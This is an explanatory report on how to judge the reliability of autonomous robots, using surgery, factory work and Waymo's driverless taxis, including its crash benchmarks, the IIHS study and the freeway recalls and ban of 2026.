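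Location makes a larger difference. Waymo estimates that for every million miles people drive on the city streets where its taxis run, 3.77 vehicles are in crashes that injure someone, 1.61 in crashes that set off an airbag, and 0.21 in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. The injury-crash rate, which includes an allowance for unreported injuries, is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a robot could be safer than San Francisco's drivers but more dangerous than Phoenix's.

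All these rates describe average drivers, including drunk ones, but to judge mastery, robots should be compared with competent drivers. According to NHTSA, 30% of road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. Excluding those deaths lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober drivers is somewhat higher because drunk drivers drove some of those miles, but nobody has a good count of how many.

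Reported rates of bile duct injury during gallbladder removal vary with how injury is defined and which patients are included. The *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* give 4 to 15 injuries per 1,000 keyhole operations. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, which pools published studies, reports 3 to 5 injuries of any kind per 1,000. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports 1.5 per 1,000 in low-risk patients and 3.3 in high-risk patients.

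Injury rates also depend on the surgeon's equipment and experience. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) examined insurance claims for about a million older Americans. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair followed 2 per 1,000 ordinary keyhole gallbladder removals and 7 per 1,000 in which the surgeon steered a robot. A second analysis, designed to allow for unmeasured differences between the patients, put the rates at 2 and 4 per 1,000. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites later studies in which experienced surgeons using robots caused at most 1 major injury per 1,000. The rate of 7 per 1,000 would therefore be an easy target for an autonomous robot. A more reasonable standard for a competent surgeon is 1 major injury per 1,000 planned operations.

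Factories have no comparable public benchmark. Defects and line stoppages depend on the product and the station, so a robot should be compared with workers doing the same job on the same line. Outsiders rarely see those workers' figures. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives success rates for two robots and compares the speed of one with a worker's, but gives no error rate for the workers.

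Manufacturers often express quality as defects per million opportunities, where an opportunity is any point at which the work could go wrong. Abdallah and colleagues cite a conversion of one major surgical injury per 1,500 operations into 95 defects per million opportunities. One in 1,500 is 667 per million operations, so the conversion must count about seven opportunities in each operation. This makes surgeons look about seven times more reliable, although the injury rate is the same. A robot developer can also make a robot look more reliable by reporting success per step instead of per finished job.

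### How errors multiply over steps

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot completes each one with probability *p*, and an error at any step spoils the job. If the errors are independent of each other, the robot completes the whole job with probability

*p*ⁿ

The clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal has 17 steps in the recordings used to train SRT-H. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes all 17 in 0.99¹⁷, or 84%, of operations. To complete them in 99% of operations, it must succeed at each step about 99.94% of the time, which allows one error in roughly 1,700 steps. When errors are rare, the chance of failing a job is close to the number of steps times the error rate per step, so a job with twice as many steps requires half the error rate to be equally reliable.

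The formula is too pessimistic if errors cluster in a few difficult cases. In an extreme case, a robot that fails every step on 1% of organs and no steps on the rest averages 99% success per step and also completes 99% of operations. The formula is too optimistic if engineers measure each step from a tidy starting position, because in a real run a poor grasp at one step makes the next one harder. Ross and colleagues analysed this compounding of errors.

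A robot can do much better if it notices errors and tries again. Let *d* be the share of errors that the robot both notices and can undo. With one retry, its success rate per step is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*

With *p* at 99% and *d* at 90%, the success rate per step rises to 99.89%, and the robot completes 98% of 17-step operations, compared with 84% without retries. Further retries add only about a tenth of a percentage point, because nearly all the remaining failures are errors that the robot missed or could not reverse. Catching and undoing more errors would help more. With a single retry per step, the robot would complete 99% of operations if it caught and undid about 95% of its errors.

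*SRT-H* relies on such corrections. Its planning network issues a new instruction, such as to repeat a movement, when the network that moves the instruments makes an error. A retry can fix a missed grasp but can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. According to Abdallah and colleagues, 71% to 97% of bile duct injuries happen primarily because surgeons misread the anatomy. A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct believes the cut is correct and has no reason to stop. A robot that made the same mistake would have a low *d* for the errors that do the most harm.

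### From success rates to hours of work

To judge a robot's success rate, a factory needs to know how much time it implies between failures. The table converts one to the other, assuming that the robot does one task every 60 seconds.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift | Chance of a shift with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 33 minutes | 14 | Almost none |
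| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 0.5 | 62% |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 0.05 | 95% |

A robot that completes one cycle a minute with a 99% success rate would need a technician's attention about five times a shift. The success rates of stations in a row multiply, just as those of steps do. If ten stations each succeed 99.9% of the time and the line keeps no stock of parts between them, a failure at any one stops all ten, and the line halts every 1 hour 40 minutes on average. If each stoppage lasts five minutes, the factory loses almost 5% of its production time.

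Human driving is far more reliable than anything in the table. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles means a police-reported crash about every 12,000 hours. One death per 91 million miles means one every 3.6 million hours, or more than 400 years of continuous driving. A learned policy reliable enough for a profitable factory station could still be far too unreliable to drive.

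### What a test with no failures proves

Let *f* be the robot's true failure rate. The chance that *n* independent attempts all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is high, a perfect test is unlikely, and by convention statisticians reject any value of *f* that would make it less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that remains possible, at 95% confidence, is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate after a few dozen attempts.

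SRT-H succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders. For that result, the exact formula gives a failure rate of up to 31%, so the true success rate could be as low as 69%. A robot with a 69% success rate would complete eight operations in a row about one time in 20. Counting the steps separately leads to the same figure. Eight operations of 17 steps make 136 steps, which limits the error rate to about 2.2% per step, and 17 steps at that error rate again give a success rate of 69%.

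A longer test proves more. Xinhua reports that a G2 robot completed 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker, PIABOT Robotics. Three divided by 2,283 is 0.13%, so the failure rate could be as high as one in about 760 tasks. At the speed of the trial, that would be an average of three failures per eight-hour shift. A robot that failed this often would still complete about one shift in 20 without an error.

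These bounds are the worst rates consistent with the test results, and the true rates may be much lower. The same calculation shows how long a perfect record must be to show that a robot meets a given standard.

| Standard, at 95% confidence | Length of the perfect record | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure per 1,000 factory tasks | About 3,000 tasks | 50 hours, at one task a minute |
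| At most 1 major bile duct injury per 1,000 removals | About 3,000 operations | 3 years, at 1,000 operations a year |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months, with 100 cars |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years, with 100 cars |

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, a robot needs about 3,000 attempts if it never fails, about 4,700 if it fails once, and about 6,300 if it fails twice. A factory can run the extra attempts easily, because it completes thousands of tasks in a few days and a dropped bracket costs little. A hospital would take much longer to complete as many operations, and each failure could leave a patient with a lifelong injury.

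### RAND's calculation for driving

The two driving rows come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

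The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. A real fleet will have fatal crashes, including some that other drivers cause. Estimating its death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the imaginary fleet 400 years to drive.

Showing that the cars are safer than people is harder still. If *h* is the human death rate per mile and *r* is the robot's true rate, the distance required is

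*r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the robot safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a robot that is 20% safer, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Smaller improvements take many more miles to prove because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator. A robot that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, while one that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion.

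Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. Their calculations are still correct, but fleets now have far more than 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, close to the minimum case of 275 million. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It has plenty for injuries, because human drivers would have been in about 1,000 injury crashes at its benchmark rates.

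By the same formula, researchers would need about 124,000 operations to show that a surgical robot causes major bile duct injuries 20% less often than once per 1,000 gallbladder removals. American surgeons remove between 300,000 and 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to Abdallah and colleagues, so the study would need a substantial share of a year's patients. Developers are unlikely to run it before approval. With fewer patients, researchers could prove a weaker claim, such as that the robot is not much worse than surgeons, but someone would have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

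### Why real tests prove less

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, but robot trials rarely are. The 2,283 tasks took place in one shift at one manufacturer, probably with similar parts and lighting. If the parts all came from a good batch, the thousandth success adds little evidence beyond the first hundred. Survey statisticians use a rough correction: when *n* attempts fall into groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent attempts. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,283 tasks are equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.13% to 1.4%.

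Selective reporting has a similar effect. A company that ran 20 shifts and publicised the best could expect one perfect shift even from a robot that averaged three failures per shift. There is no sign that PIABOT did this, but a test is much more convincing if the company announces its length in advance and publishes the result whatever happens.

Software updates are a deeper problem because they change the system that engineers have tested. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations where no change was intended, so a good record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. Suppose one version of a driverless taxi covers 20 million miles before the next update. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 75 injury crashes at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, but only about 0.2 deaths would be expected at the national rate. The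 version would therefore be replaced long before anyone could measure its fatality rate.

Waymo pools the miles driven by its different software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data in each part, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers have long grouped different versions of safety features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the company's cars have been safer so far, but it cannot show that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones. Waymo uses a separate set of checks to approve each release.

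Conditions and the human benchmark also change over time, so a robot that beats the human average at the start of a trial might not beat it by the end. The American road death rate was 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. Deaths from January to March 2026 were 4.3% lower than a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. Surgeons have improved too, with serious bile duct injuries in ordinary keyhole operations falling from 3 per 1,000 in 2010 to about 1 per 1,000 in 2019 in the American claims data.

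Fair comparisons also need similar cases on both sides. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human figures to Waymo's by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also acknowledges that its main cities have no appreciable snow. In surgery, a robot that operated only on low-risk patients and injured 1.5 per 1,000 would be no safer than surgeons, who injure low-risk patients at the same rate. It would seem safer if it were compared with surgeons' rate across all patients, which is about 2.3 per 1,000.

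The hardest failures to rule out are those caused by events that never occur in the test. If one patient in ten has a certain anatomical variation, a random sample of eight patients has a 43% chance of including nobody with it. The chance was higher in the gallbladder work because the researchers excluded organs with abnormal anatomy.

Rare hazards can also be numerous. If a robot faces 1,000 different hazards, and each causes a failure once in a million attempts, together they cause one failure per 1,000 attempts. Engineers who tested the robot 10,000 times would find about ten of these hazards, and fixing all ten would lower the failure rate by only 1%. This is one reason progress can seem to stall after a robot handles all the common cases.

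### What simulation, near misses and staged release can add

Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of evidence alongside road miles, including simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies. They doubted that even all of these together would establish the cars' reliability before the public began to use them.

Simulation is most useful for events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. One way to write a car's crash rate is as a sum over situations:

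crash rate = Σ (how often the situation arises per mile × the chance of a crash when it does)

A simulator can estimate the second factor by running the same situation thousands of times. It can also run old and new versions of the software through identical scenes, which partly solves the problem of updates. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because software that obeys the speed limit will not start a crash by speeding.

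But only data from real roads can show how often each situation arises, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of. More simulated miles also can't correct a mistake in the simulator. If its pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, a billion miles will produce a precise but wrong estimate. The problem is worse for tasks that involve contact, because small errors in friction or tissue stiffness change the outcome.

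Near misses, such as hard braking or a surgeon's last-second correction, are much more common than injuries. About 400 near misses are enough to estimate their rate to within 10%, so engineers can learn within weeks whether an update has made a robot worse. Test drivers' interventions are useful in the same way. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each one to judge whether the car would have crashed without it.

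Predicting injuries from near misses requires a stable ratio between the two, and the ratio for people may not hold for robots. Such ratios can differ widely. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one that seriously injures or kills someone, while its cars have had about 60. The figure for its cars is very uncertain because it rests on only three serious crashes, but the human ratio would have predicted about ten. A prediction could just as easily be too low, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake hard and so records no near miss before it hits someone.

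Staged release means starting with a few robots under narrow conditions and expanding as the record grows. After *n* attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so another *n* attempts could bring three failures on average. A developer who at most doubles the total number of attempts at each stage therefore limits the plausible harm per stage to about three failures, provided that the conditions and the software stay the same. If the developer adds freeways or snow, the earlier miles are weak evidence about the new risk, and the count should largely start again.

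Staged release limits the damage if developers are wrong about a robot's reliability, but it does not prove that reliability in advance, and the first people exposed still face an unmeasured risk. Kalra and Paddock accepted this and suggested that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability for pilot studies, and that regulators plan from the start to revise their rules as results come in.

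Early stages usually include a person who can step in, which protects the public but makes the results harder to interpret. If a surgeon takes over in one operation in 50, the injury rate reflects the work of both the robot and the surgeon. To estimate how the robot would have done alone, the team has to review the recordings and judge whether each takeover prevented an injury. If one takeover in 20 prevented a major injury, the robot alone would have caused at least one per 1,000 operations, which is a competent surgeon's total rate.

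## How safely do driverless cars drive, and how long did it take to get there?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless taxis are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But on freeways they repeatedly drove into lanes closed for road works, and California banned them from its freeways in November 2026. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public and about six more to reach half a million trips a week.

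### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
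| Anyone injured | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

The counts include every crash of each kind, whoever caused it. There were only three serious crashes, so the 95% reduction is a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The airbag and injury figures are based on many more crashes and are much more precise.

The size of the reduction varies between cities.

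| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

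Most of this variation comes from the human drivers. Their injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest. A percentage from one city is therefore a poor predictor of the percentage in another. Waymo's own crash rate is probably a better predictor if the new city has similar roads and weather.

Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

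In many of these crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but its airbag data suggest this, because a front airbag usually goes off in the car that does the hitting. When a human driver is in a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle, one goes off in the driver's own vehicle about two-thirds of the time. For Waymo's cars, the share is about one in six. Better software can prevent some of these crashes, for example by braking less abruptly, but it cannot prevent every crash caused by other drivers not paying attention.

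### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

For the counties where its taxis run, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how many miles people drive. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways.

It then adjusts for where in each county the taxis go, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The adjusted benchmark is

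Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. The county average is 4. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. The adjustment is sound in principle, but it can raise the human rate considerably, so the comparison depends on doing it correctly. Waymo publishes the miles and crash counts for each map cell so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

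The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes, based on a federal estimate, that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to match. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer than human drivers. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

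### The insurers' study

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places.

To account for differences in crash reporting, Waymo raises the human count, while IIHS researchers reduced the driverless cars' count to the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicate records and incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes from all companies between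 2021 and 2024. They then judged each crash by the impact, the damage and the injuries, and concluded that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them.

Waymo's cars were in 64 of those crashes with nobody at the wheel, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to exclude adds some uncertainty, but they would have had to wrongly exclude well over 100 Waymo crashes to erase the advantage.

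IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than people in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 90%, which is for injuries, because IIHS counted all reportable crashes, including those that only damage property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer across all four cities, almost exactly Waymo's result. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin with 84% fewer injury crashes than people, so the early result there was probably bad luck.

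Two teams using different methods therefore agree about injuries, though they are not fully independent because IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not volunteer their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Objections to the figures

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of American insurers and consumer and health groups, has objected that Waymo's cars sometimes crash while empty. Unlike a car with a human driver, a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside who can be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries might come from empty cars rather than better driving.

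Waymo replies that its figures count anyone hurt in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag data seem to resolve most of the objection. If empty seats explained the result, airbag crashes would have fallen much less than injury crashes, but both fell by 82%. Single-vehicle crashes are an even clearer test, because an empty car that hits a pole injures nobody but would still set off an airbag. Human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle airbag crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had none.

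Another objection is that average drivers are too low a standard. There is no crash rate for competent drivers alone, but if they had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer than competent drivers. Newer cars with better safety equipment do not explain the gap. In a 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars generated 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from the most recent model years. There is no comparable evidence for deaths, as RAND's calculation would predict for a fleet of this size.

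A more serious limitation is that crash counts miss dangerous driving that causes no crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes Waymo taxis driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had updated all its cars by 17 November 2025, and recalled the earlier software the next month. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo reported no collisions, so the incidents don't affect its crash rate, but they do mean the cars were failing at part of the task, since a competent driver stops for a school bus.

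### Freeways and road works

Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its experience on freeways since late 2025 shows how much a good safety record depends on the conditions in which the cars were driven.

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides on 12 November 2025 in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, at all hours. They were the first driverless freeway rides from any American taxi service, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

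Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into planned road works on 11 April 2026, and that the same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, because the software either failed to recognise the road works or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and recalled the software on 3,871 cars in June.

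The new software was meant to recognise road works better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in them. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closed area. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, less than six weeks after the incidents in the Bay Area. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides returned in late July, starting in Phoenix. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said it was returning to its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

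On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger rides. The DMV complained of "recurring incursions" despite the earlier restriction and fixes (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in all five markets, including those outside California. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

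On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that 11 entries into closed lanes led to the freeway recall. On 28 November, Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem, and its taxis were still off the freeways. The DMV has given no date for lifting its ban. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to road works, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

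None of the drives into closed lanes caused a reported collision or injury, and Waymo called the episodes largely isolated. In their public statements, Waymo and the DMV don't say how often human drivers make the same mistake, though some certainly do. The DMV still had good reason to act before someone was hurt, because road workers are on foot and the cars were travelling at speed. The cars had driven so few freeway miles that a crash rate would show the danger only after several people had died.

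Freeways have no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, but a driverless car still has to know which lanes are open, and this can change overnight. Waymo can load planned closures into its maps, which should help with cases like those in Phoenix. For other closures, the car has to recognise a few cones and a sign at 65 miles an hour, with fewer chances than on a city street to stop and ask for help.

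The incidents were also heavily clustered, with 12 of the 13 in the first recall happening on just two days. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver will probably read it correctly. But Waymo's cars all run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, every car that follows is likely to misread it too until a person notices. Millions of miles of good driving are therefore weak evidence of how the cars will handle a situation that is new to the software, even if many cars drove those miles.

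It is hard to judge how well the June fix worked. There were 13 incursions before it and 11 in the recall that followed, but the rate per mile could still have fallen if the cars were driving many more freeway miles by then. Outsiders can't find out unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage.

The service on ordinary streets has kept growing. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, and in late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) notes that this growth keeps exposing the cars to situations they have no scripted response for. Denver will probably add snow, which is missing from the record up to June.

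### How often do people help the cars?

When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can request advice from a remote assistant, but the software still does the driving. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the start, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with good industry practice.

Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, gave the clearest figures on how often driverless cars get remote help. In 2023 it said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and about once every four or five miles in the city. If requests came at random, only about a third of five-mile trips would have had none. Cruise also said its cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, so some of the trips with requests would presumably have gone fine without help.

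Waymo's staffing level gives the best estimate of how often its cars get human help. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road and every assistant were always helping one of them, each car would get help 2.3% of the time on average. Assistants are presumably idle for part of their shifts, which lowers the figure, and some cars are parked, which raises it. Either way, one assistant can support dozens of cars, so the cars are not being driven remotely.

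Human assistance works well when cars get into difficulty at different times. On 20 December 2025, power failures switched off traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. There were too few assistants to handle so many requests at once, so the answers came late. California's regulator later questioned the company about the episode.

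### Tesla and other American services

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* summarises Waymo's position that a fully autonomous car needs several kinds of sensor to be safe at scale. The case for cameras is that people drive with little more than their eyes, and that cheap sensors make it possible to build many more cars.

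Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat to supervise. Its newer Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, which collects news reports, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in early December 2026 that Cybercabs get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely. This is teleoperation, which goes further than Waymo's remote assistance, and the stretches that staff drive are not evidence of what the software can do.

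Tesla's safety record is difficult to assess. IIHS says Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage. Tesla's very large number of miles with customers at the wheel don't show how safely its cars drive on their own, because those customers are supposed to supervise constantly. Cameras alone may be sufficient, but there is no public evidence yet comparable to Waymo's.

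Other American services are at an earlier stage. Hyundai-backed Motional, in partnership with Uber, removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas taxis at the beginning of December 2026.

### Chinese taxis and driverless trucks

Driverless taxis are also a large business in China. Baidu, which owns the Apollo Go service, said it was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets. Volumes like these would be hard to sustain if the cars often crashed or got stuck, and they show that companies other than Waymo can run driverless taxis at scale outside the United States. But to show that the cars are safer than Chinese drivers, researchers would need crash counts and mileage that they could match to local conditions, as Waymo and IIHS did in the United States.

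Trucks are further behind. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Kodiak first ran its trucks without drivers on private roads in the oil fields of West Texas, where there is little other traffic. It now plans to carry goods for IKEA on Interstate 45. AIAIAI.FYI lists a report from early December 2026 that Kodiak put its readiness for this at 99% and would not start driverless highway runs until its safety case was complete. The 99% is the company's own measure of its preparations, not of how often the truck would fail.

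Waymo has withdrawn from freeways and kept most of its taxi business, but a long-distance trucking company depends on freeways. Its trucks also need much more room to stop than cars do, so they must recognise a closed lane from further away. Truck developers therefore have to solve the problem that halted Waymo's freeway rides before they can offer much of a service.

### From desert races to half a million trips a week

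The modern effort to build driverless cars began with races organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Waymo has the longest continuous record, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gives the dates of Waymo's main launches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | No vehicle finishes DARPA's 142-mile desert course, and the best covers about 7 miles |
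| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a course on the streets of a disused air base, among other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides through Austin in a Google car with nobody else on board |
| November 2017 | Waymo says it is testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat |
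| December 2018 | Waymo starts a paid service, still with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022 to 2024 | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| November 2026 | Waymo carries more than half a million trips a week, on surface streets only |

Reports of how many places Waymo served in November 2026 differ because they count different things. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas. Half a million trips a week across 4,488 cars is about 16 trips per car per day.

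How long development took depends on what counts as the first convincing demonstration. The 2007 race is a reasonable choice because the cars had to follow traffic rules and deal with other moving vehicles without help. It took 13 years from then to reach a public driverless service and 19 to reach the present scale. But the race took place on a closed course, under conditions the organisers controlled. The 2015 Austin ride was on public streets with nobody present who could take over. Counting from that ride, it took 5 years to reach a public service and 11 to reach the present scale.

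Waymo's researchers published a comparison of its cars with human drivers in 2024, after 7.1 million rider-only miles, and a more detailed one in 2025, after 56.7 million. The public in Phoenix had been riding without a driver for about four years before the first comparison, so early passengers could not have known from crash statistics how safe the cars were.

Waymo's service is still small compared with ordinary driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so in about 45 minutes they cover the total distance in Waymo's record through June 2026. Driverless taxis have become a normal business in some cities, but they are far from widespread nationwide.

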